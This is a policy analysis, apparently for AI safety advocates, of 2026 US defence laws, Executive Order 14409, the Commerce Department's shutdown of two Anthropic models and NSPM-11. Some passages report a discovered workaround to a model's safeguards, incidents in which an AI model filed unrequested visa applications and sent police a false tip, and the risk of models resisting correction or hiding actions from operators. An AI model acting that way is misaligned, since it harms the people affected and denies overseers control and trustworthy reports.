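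Carson did not name the law or the programme. The law was likely Section 1545 of the fiscal 2024 act, which ordered a study of vulnerability in military applications of AI. The dates and the choice of office fit, but the section's title does not mention interacting models.

Carson gives the campaign much of the credit for DARPA's programme, and concludes that years of pressure can matter more than a perfectly written bill. That is plausible, since DARPA's staff had to think about the question to object to it. But nobody at DARPA had told Carson about the programme, and by 2024 many researchers had come to the same question without help from Congress. One participant's recollection isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

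The advice about DARPA is sound either way. A phone call to a former programme manager before the first draft might have saved a year. Carson also advises advocates to prepare for the delay after a bill passes, when an agency typically has 180 days or a year before it must act. They can use that time to find out who will write the report and what evidence that person lacks.

Carson sees an advantage in raising a subject early, before it affects anyone's business. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz organised against SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, whereas almost nobody outside DARPA cared enough about interacting language models to fight over them. The drawback of raising the subject early was that people responded with blank looks for two years.

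### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 act requires some of the most senior people in the Pentagon to plan for AGI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill in July 2025 that proposed an AGI steering committee. The House and Senate defence bills each had a version, and the negotiators drew on both. They published their compromise that December, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, and it became law on the 18th.

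By then the committee's name no longer included AGI. It was now the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Kraus notes that an earlier version of the bill had defined AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The final law mentions AGI several times but does not define it. The blander name may have made the proposal easier to accept, but without a definition, officials could write about somewhat better chatbots and claim to have covered AGI.

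The full text is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, several under secretaries and the head of the CDAO. The committee must forecast the development of AI, assess what America's adversaries are doing, and write a policy for evaluating and governing systems more advanced than any that exist today. It must also plan safeguards so that people keep making the appropriate decisions and can override the AI. The law requires those safeguards only "to the extent practical".

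The department had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign as of 30 June that it had done so or that the committee had met. The law does not require the department to announce either, so both may have happened. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March asking for a staff briefing within 60 days, so some people in Congress may know whether they did.

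The committee's report, due on 31 January 2027, is the first thing the public is entitled to see. It must be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, and the deputy secretary must publish it. The law requires the committee to meet only once every three months, so even if the department kept to its April deadline, the members may meet just three or four times before the report is due.

Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues expect its busy principals to be tempted to send subordinates, who could produce a report that satisfies the law but puts off the hardest disagreements. After that report, the committee continues for eleven months, until the end of 2027, with no further report to write. It could do its most useful work in that time if someone makes it put its findings into practice, or it could stop meeting.

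### A common test for military AI

Section 1533 of the same act requires a team led by the head of the CDAO to develop a standard way of assessing AI models that the department uses or is considering. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) lists what the method must include, such as performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The level of scrutiny is supposed to depend on the risk of the particular use, as Khlaaf and West argue it should. The team must also set out how to use other agencies' assessments, so the department might accept a good test from CAISI.

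Congress did not say how well a model must perform. Basumallik and colleagues find this somewhat reasonable, because a threshold written into law could soon be out of date and would be hard to change. But Congress left several important terms undefined, and the timetable is slow for a department that wants to use new models within 30 days of their release.

| Deadline | What the law requires | Who must hear about it |
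|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Set up the steering committee | Nobody |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team | Congressional defence committees |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose offices to lead on particular uses of AI | Congressional defence committees |
| 31 January 2027 | Report on advanced AI and AGI | Congressional defence committees and the public |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment method | Congressional defence committees |
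| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | Congressional defence committees |

Section 1533 requires the department to brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, so it owes no briefing on a step it doesn't complete. A better clause would require a briefing on the date each step is due, whether or not the work is finished.

The compulsory assessments may also miss some of the most dangerous systems. They cover only "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year in the department and meet other conditions, and they exclude systems used solely for research and testing. A targeting tool for 50 specialists would therefore not need an assessment, however serious its mistakes might be, though an office assistant with thousands of users could.

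Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, says it helped Section 1533 survive the final negotiations and helped shape both chambers' versions of what became Section 1535. The group was clearly active on these provisions, but only the negotiators could say whether its work changed the outcome.

The group also claims to have advocated directly for Section 1513, which may turn out to be the strongest of the three. The department must develop AI security standards that cover dangers such as theft, insider threats and tampering with training data, and make them binding on the relevant contractors. It must weigh the benefits of the standards against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Unlike ignoring a report, ignoring a contract term could lose a supplier business.

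### What a mandated committee or report achieves

A report can give officials permission to work on a subject, though it does not itself make any weapon or model safer. A colonel who wants to study loss of control no longer has to explain why, because Congress has ordered the department to do it. This is most useful to officials who believe the danger is real but lack authority. Basumallik and colleagues add that the Pentagon has used similar committees to advance work on software and autonomous systems.

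They also warn that such committees sometimes do little more than signal that Congress cares. Kraus expects a related problem with Section 1533, because the people applying it work under a strategy that tolerates more risk than Congress seemed to want. Orders to study something have the least effect on officials who, like Hegseth, accept the danger but put speed first.

A small reporting duty can lead to a larger one. In the fiscal 2024 act, Congress required a briefing whenever the department changed Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The next act added annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act then required written notice, with reasons, within 30 days of any waiver of the directive. Congress is now much more likely to learn of a waiver, though these provisions give it no power to stop one.

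A report's effect therefore depends on who reads it. Basumallik and colleagues think that even one or two persistent members of Congress could keep the steering committee from being forgotten. Banks may be one such member, although the topics he suggested concerned competition with China. Members interested only in that competition could encourage the department to write mostly about how to win it. Advocates could give other members' staff a short list of questions for January, such as which senior officials attended, what evidence of loss of control they examined, and which planned deployment they would change as a result.

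If an advocate can get only a report, it is worth having as long as it is public, has a due date and makes a named official responsible. But a report is not worth giving up a binding rule for if the rule had a realistic chance of passing.

### Weapons, nuclear launch and AI incidents in the fiscal 2027 bill

In 2026 Congress considered going further, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models prompted several bills, mostly from Democrats. On 3 June Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, whose president is Mark Beall, wrote to both armed services committees. They asked for a law requiring a human operator to approve every lethal attack, with enough time and information to exercise real judgment.

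The letter relied on a statement by Vance, whom Republicans would find hard to dismiss. He had told Air Force cadets a few days earlier that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". The groups pointed out that the department could rewrite its policy at any time without a vote in Congress. They also complained that the policy did not define its main requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

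The Senate committee kept that phrase but added to it. People would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. Commanders would retain "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, an idea that Senator Mark Kelly had promoted, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. The committee's text would also write the department's existing review of autonomous weapons into law. That would address the complaint that a secretary could rewrite the rules alone, but the text would not require a person to approve each attack.

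The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Liang notes that the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Without that money, the requirement could lead to long delays or superficial tests.

The Senate text would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The rule is narrow because AI could still analyse a warning of attack or recommend targets, and a president with only minutes to decide might depend heavily on both.

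The subcommittee's May draft listed eight subjects for the new weapons policy. The House committee approved its bill late on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). That version gave the Pentagon more freedom, ordering it to update the policy within a year but leaving most of the details to the department. By July the House text also required procedures to identify which person had authorised, supervised or ended a use of force.

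The House would extend the policy to AI that helps people plan attacks and choose targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Clark said the department had used many such tools to plan strikes in the war with Iran, although it is almost impossible to see how they reach a decision. In the older process, planners with different expertise could check one another's work. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, agreed that Congress should oversee these tools but worried that it would be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improved.

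Both chambers also proposed collecting records of AI failures. The Senate's repository would include near misses. The fuller scheme in the House subcommittee's draft would cover any system that causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or could foreseeably have caused significant harm. Service members and contractors could report problems without retaliation, and for some incidents the department would have to confirm that a fix worked before using the system again. Congress would receive an unclassified report every year until 2031.

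The incident records, though modestly worded, could be important to AI safety because they would give security officials a list of failures in their own systems. That is better evidence than any outsider's scenario. Commanders also have less reason to resist a reporting scheme than a ban.

Neither bill was mainly about restraining AI. The same House draft would make it a legal objective to deploy new models within 30 days. The Senate Armed Services Committee's own summary lists the use of AI agents "at scale and speed" alongside the weapons rules.

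The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's version. On 8 December the House committee released what it called the final text, the 4,110-page *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It contains a forestry act and a water resources act, and its research provisions include a trial of automated data security for AI systems. Negotiators had six months to change or drop the committees' AI proposals, so the June texts show what each side wanted but aren't a reliable guide to what will become law.

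The Senate released a version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The House Rules Committee planned to take up its text on 9 December. Senators wanted to combine the defence bill with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government open after its temporary funding ran out that Friday.

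## Getting an executive order signed and carried out

An executive order needs no vote in Congress, but Executive Order 14409 took eight weeks of argument after Anthropic announced Mythos. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand and signed a slightly weaker version twelve days later. Ten days after that, his Commerce Department used a different law to force two of Anthropic's models out of use. The order is a well-documented case of a reluctant administration adopting something close to what safety advocates wanted, though much of the information about what happened inside the administration comes from anonymous officials.

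### The factions

Bessent pressed for the order after the alarm over Mythos. Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

Sacks led the opposition, although he had left the White House staff earlier in the year to co-chair the president's council of science advisers. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued to argue for Sacks's views inside the White House. Sacks did not deny the danger, but he said that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months whatever American companies did, so the government should strengthen its own systems now (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*). If he was right, holding back an American model would protect a hospital's network only until a foreign model caught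 up.

Hegseth was openly contemptuous of Anthropic, and one person familiar with the administration called Bessent "the more reasonable actor" by comparison. But Hegseth had less reason than Sacks to resist the order, because it let an agency in his department decide which models the government should review.

Some of the people who took the danger seriously also fought one another. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, coordinates cyber defence policy from the White House. Bessent had called his office too slow, and Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Cai and colleagues write that the two men disagreed from the early stages about who was responsible for what. An advocate who worked only through Bessent's staff would have risked making an opponent of Cairncross, even though he had no objection to the order's purpose.

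### Civilian testers or the NSA

Officials first had to decide how much to ask of companies. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said publicly that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Wiles and Sacks played this down, and Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". The FDA comparison may still have hurt the draft, because it gave opponents a vivid example of where voluntary testing could lead.

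They also disagreed about whether a civilian office or the security agencies should do the testing. Days after CAISI announced its new testing agreements, someone told its staff to take down the web page about them and gave no reason, Axios reported.

There are good arguments for having either the NSA or a civilian office such as CAISI test AI models. The NSA knows how foreign hackers work and can compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence. But it can publish little, and because it also breaks into foreign systems, it may have reasons to keep quiet about a flaw that a model discovers. A civilian office can publish its methods and work openly with foreign institutes and companies. CAISI had experience testing frontier models, but its budget was too small to test many of them thoroughly.

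The order mostly settled the dispute in the security agencies' favor. It made the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security jointly responsible for designing the review process, and let the NSA director decide which models were powerful enough to need review. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only had to be consulted.

### The cancelled signing

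On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. Some were already in the air when the White House cancelled it (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. What Zuckerberg and Musk told him is not public. An official said Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it".

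Trump told reporters that he canceled the order because he disliked parts of it and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Those were strange reasons to cancel it, since most of the order directed agencies to secure their own networks, and companies were free to ignore the part about reviewing models.

Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice. The drafters had expected this objection and included a sentence disclaiming any licensing requirement. The disclaimer could not resolve the fear, which was about what later officials would do once a review process existed.

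The draft also let the government keep a model under review for up to 90 days. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. All six could have been under review at once with 90-day reviews, compared with about two at a time with 30-day reviews. An industry source also worried that a long American review would stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

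Some of the opposition had little to do with the order's text. One source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Another objection was that the Treasury had no obvious expertise in finding software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, concluded that opponents objected to the government having "any settled role at all". They thought voluntary measures were the most this administration would accept, and that advocates were wrong to think of them as a first step.

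Axios' source said Trump "just hates regulation", which can't be the whole explanation because he signed nearly the same document less than two weeks later. The White House had no reliable way to hear and settle objections before the president's schedule was fixed, which gave unusual power to whoever called last. Sacks could block the order even though he no longer had a role in drafting it.

### Whether Sacks won

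Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the signed text with the May draft and found two notable differences, both in the section on reviewing models.

| Subject | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through that director |
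| Participation by companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Test for deciding which models to review | Classified, led by the NSA | Classified, with the NSA director deciding |
| Mandatory licensing | Disclaimed | Disclaimed in the same words |

Some in the industry had wanted the window cut to 14 days. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text of the order, allows the public to wait longer than 30 days. The 30 days end when a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have it before the public does.

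The NSA's test covers only hacking ability, so a model that resisted its operators' instructions but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review as what the order calls a "covered frontier model". The timetable also depends on a planned release, so it does little about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. Advocates worried about loss of control did not get a test for it, but they did get a process that could later expand to include it.

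Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vance, thought Sacks "won the battle" by delaying the order but "lost the war" when Trump signed almost the same document. BGR has a stake in the matter, but the texts support its view. The delay saved companies 60 days on each covered model and left the NSA's role and the choice of trusted partners unchanged.

Sacks kept mandatory testing out of the order, although the May draft had not included it either. Cooksey could not have known that within two weeks of the signing, an official would be demanding a licence for an AI model, which was close to what Sacks had feared. The official used an existing law, so stopping the order entirely might not have prevented the demand.

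### The government stops two Anthropic models

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

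At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would face criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*).

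The review process Trump had ordered ten days earlier did not exist yet. Lutnick relied on export controls, which let the government require a licence before sensitive technology goes to foreigners. Commerce can send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying it needs such a licence. It has fairly regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

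It is unclear whether the law covers this. The model's weights stayed on American servers, and the foreigners could only send the model questions and read its answers. Commerce can treat sharing technical knowledge with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", but Reddie notes that people still dispute whether using an AI model counts. Despite these legal doubts, which Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also reported, Anthropic complied and negotiated.

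The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 did not protect the company. It states that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, but an official could still require one under another law. The closing provisions also preserve agencies' existing powers. Advocates and companies negotiating such a disclaimer should check whether it restricts the government's powers under other laws or only those under the order.

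Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If administration officials believed this, they had good reason to act before finishing a long review, since they could restore access later but could not undo an attack on a hospital or a bank.

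Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed a small number of software flaws, which less capable models could also find. In one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic said that every other model it tested could do the same. If so, the shutdown had little security benefit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the answer, and the government has not published an analysis that would let outsiders check either version. Kelley (2026) reported in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* that more than 30 people from industry and universities asked for the model's return, arguing that defenders needed it to repair networks.

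On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after the models had gone offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In that time Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refused more harmless requests. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

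The administration obtained these useful commitments by pressuring one company. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the action before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks, and that it hadn't needed review by other agencies. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process, according to S&P Global (2026). Companies can still formally decline to take part, but few will feel free to after that answer.

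An advocate who wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous release could count this as progress, but Lutnick's power came without a public standard, a deadline or an independent review. An official could use it just as easily against a company for political reasons, and some people suspected this had happened, because Hegseth had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that applied equally to everyone. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set out in law.

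### A classified test and an unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to prepare the classified test and the framework for voluntary review. They met the deadline for the framework, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review what people familiar with the meeting called a draft, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Companies were already working with the government on new models by then. OpenAI had worked closely with it before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google had shared a model designed for cyber work.

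By 13 October the White House had still not published the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system and asked which models it covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Politico's sources said it would apply only to the most capable American models.

Semafor published a reasonable case for keeping the tests private. The government mainly wants early knowledge of what new models can do, which helps American spies as well as the people defending American networks. Publishing a test could also show foreign hackers which abilities the NSA considers most valuable, and developers might train their models to score just below the threshold. The article also argued that there was little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

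Most of these reasons for secrecy apply to the test rather than to the framework. A foreign hacker gains little from knowing how many days a review takes, which official signs the decision or how a company can appeal. If those details are secret, a developer outside the meetings may not know whether the rules apply to it, and Congress and the public cannot tell whether anyone follows them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also argued for verifiable evidence over faith in institutions.

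The order requires the process for testing models to be classified, but it neither forbids publishing the framework nor requires it. In an administration that distrusts outside critics, officials will usually choose not to publish it.

Funding was another weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse the order told it to set up, which is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The paper also warned that a government store of sensitive information about models would attract hackers.

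### The testers move closer to the White House

In the June dispute, Kessler told Congress that assessing the risks of models was CAISI's job, not his bureau's. CAISI then lost some of its independence. In October, Reuters cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The change had begun about six months earlier, when Lutnick invited both men to help manage the centre.

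ABC News reported that by November the head of CAISI's parent institute was also serving as CAISI's acting director. The same story compared CAISI's work with car safety, where government researchers run crash tests and publish the results. A car maker would find it hard to get an embarrassing crash test withdrawn, but CAISI's staff no longer publish their reports and now answer partly to people who also have to keep the AI companies cooperative.

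The move may have advantages. A tester who finds something alarming could reach the president's staff in an hour, and Cairncross would have less reason to set up a competing team. But without publication, outsiders can't tell whether being close to power has made the testers more influential or more obedient.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, was to report to him and Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). Its members also include Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), so both camps in the administration are represented. That could bring objections out early or give each camp another place to block a measure. Trump also said the force would consult public interest groups and religious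 organisations, so an advocate has grounds to request a meeting even without friends in the White House.

Five days later the force went further than the executive order had. It said that every AI company must immediately report incidents involving its models and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional", according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The force was responding to Anthropic, which had told the government about several incidents. In one, a model it was testing submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department website. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had hacked its systems. In Philadelphia, an Anthropic model had sent police a false tip about a murder.

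Advocates had long wanted incident reporting. Failures in government systems led the government to demand it within days, whereas a policy paper might not have brought that about in years. But the announcement was legally weak, because it cited no statute, did not define an incident and named no penalty for failing to report one. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, which may give the government some leverage. Companies will probably report serious failures anyway, because they remember what happened in June, but a firm with an embarrassing minor incident could decide that the demand does not cover it.

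### Choices for an advocate

Testing a model, deciding whether it is dangerous and acting on that decision are different jobs, and asking for a "lead agency" obscures this. In June 2026, CAISI had the civilian testers, the NSA formally had the deciding vote, and Lutnick had the only power anyone used. An advocate should name an office for each job in the draft order and check that whoever must act has the statutory authority to do so. Bessent was a valuable sponsor, but his department's large role gave opponents an argument.

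The list of veto points should include people outside the government whose calls the president answers. It is worth offering them a concession before the text is final. In the May draft, that concession might have been 30 days. If 30 days was acceptable in June, it might have been acceptable in May, which would have avoided the public humiliation. The guest list for the cancelled ceremony also gave opponents a deadline, so a quiet signing may be safer, though it gives up the publicity of an Oval Office event.

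An order cannot create a licensing system that Congress has not authorised, so asking for voluntary terms may be realistic. But the order can still set out what happens when companies refuse. For example, it could require officials to report within six months on which developers had declined a review, and to list the existing laws they could use in response. This would annoy people like Sacks, but it would be more honest than a process that is called voluntary but can be made compulsory by an unpublished letter. Requiring tests of every covered model would need authorisation from Congress.

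The order itself has to require publication of the framework, since the White House was free to publish it and didn't. One sentence would be enough: "The framework shall be published within 60 days, except for those parts that would reveal the content of the classified test." A second could require yearly figures for the number of models reviewed, the average length of a review and the number of releases that officials delayed. Security officials can accept both requirements because neither would reveal anything useful to an enemy. If they refuse even the yearly figures, the advocate can conclude that secrecy about the test was not their main concern.

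## Changing the military's own rules on AI

An officer who runs a drone programme works mostly under the department's own directives, service instructions and test standards, and may never read an executive order or a defence bill. Advocates want safeguards in these internal documents because staff apply them every day, whether or not they care about AI safety. Such rules can also last a long time. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012 and has survived three changes of president, while NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence, lasted less than twenty months.

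### How a principle becomes a test

A department-wide rule usually begins as a draft in one office of the secretary's staff. That office sends it to the services, the Joint Staff, the lawyers and anyone else whose work it affects, all of whom can ask for changes. The secretary or deputy secretary then signs it. The services write their own instructions to match, programme managers turn those into requirements for a particular system, and testers check whether the system meets them.

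Changing the military's rules on AI can take years. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces this process for the defence department's ethical principles on AI. The defence secretary adopted the principles in February 2020. In May 2021 the deputy secretary set out six priorities for applying them, under the name Responsible AI. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks and assigned them to particular offices. One of the first tasks the offices completed was to name or hire people to lead the rest.

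Advocates tend to focus on high-level principles, but the maximum acceptable number of failures is often set in a test plan.

### The safeguards up to 2024

According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Ash Carter issued the first American policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, when he was deputy defence secretary. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, led the group that drafted it. An autonomous weapon uses sensors and software to find, identify and attack targets without a person directing it. The directive makes certain senior officials responsible for overseeing how the defence department develops, tests and uses such weapons, with some exceptions.

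Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, summarised its safeguards in a letter to Hegseth. They are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate only within a set area, allow people to stop them and withstand enemy tampering. Testers can check all of these without taking a position on AGI.

The directive is looser than officials sometimes suggest. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can allow a weapon to choose its own targets after a person has activated it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, however, quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The department says little about which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is.

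The directive is also limited to weapons, whereas much military AI only advises people. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing warned that AI targeting might move faster than people could check it. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what the directive's central term, "autonomous weapons", meant and that the directive's definitions needed an update.

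Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, took on a revision of the directive in 2022, and the department issued the revised version in January 2023. He told NOTUS that his team had written it to adapt to new technology.

The 2020 principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off, which is close to the safeguard advocates now want against loss of control. The principles date from Trump's first term, so an advocate can cite them to Republican officials without defending Biden's policies.

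NSM-25 was more specific. Its accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, listed "high-impact" uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)'s *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or remove people from the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. EPIC had long campaigned for limits on government AI, but it is unclear whether any outside group secured a particular ban.

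### "Responsible AI" after January 2026

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 kept the term Responsible AI, which had covered the department's duty to test its systems, but broadened its meaning. GAO reports that Responsible AI must now also use models "free from usage policy constraints" (suppliers' rules on use) that could limit lawful military applications. The strategy also made a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it.

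The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, had already lost some of its standing. In August 2025 it stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, a sceptic of AI oversight. The change was intended to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

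### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It rescinded NSM-25 and directed agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the newest models "without delay". It also defined four qualities that military and intelligence AI should have.

| Quality | Meaning in NSPM-11 | A question for testers |
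|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | How often does it fail at the job the service bought it for? |
| Robust | Maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended conditions | What does it do when an enemy feeds it false data? |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Does it keep to the commander's aim when a shortcut would score better? |
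| Controllable | People can monitor it and take corrective action | Can an operator stop it, and does it ever resist? |

The last two definitions cover much of what advocates mean by alignment and loss of control, although the memorandum uses neither term. An AI agent that hid its actions from its operators would not meet the memorandum's definition of controllable.

The requirement is weaker than the definitions because agencies must assure only that systems are "designed to be" reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, not that they are. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) goes further than the memorandum and promises that systems in the field "are robust, steerable, controllable". The memorandum next requires "rigorous" testing to assure reliability, among other things, but leaves out the other three qualities. A department could test whether a model usually gives the right answer,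 never test whether it accepts correction, and still claim to have followed that passage.

The memorandum sets no acceptable failure rate either, and it does not say whether speed or testing takes priority when they conflict. Hegseth's strategy puts speed first, so a programme manager who has to choose already knows which the secretary prefers.

Under a less noticed provision, agencies must give priority to research on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The department needs this research to meet its own standard. A laboratory that studies alignment could therefore apply for defence money without disguising its work. The memorandum provides no money itself, so funding depends on what Congress appropriates.

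### Survival or replacement

Horowitz, who served under Biden, sees more continuity than change. The memorandum makes commanders answerable for how they use AI, and he writes in the Council on Foreign Relations assessment that experts from both parties had argued for this for years. He adds that an update to Directive 3000.09 was already expected and made sense given how fast the technology was changing.

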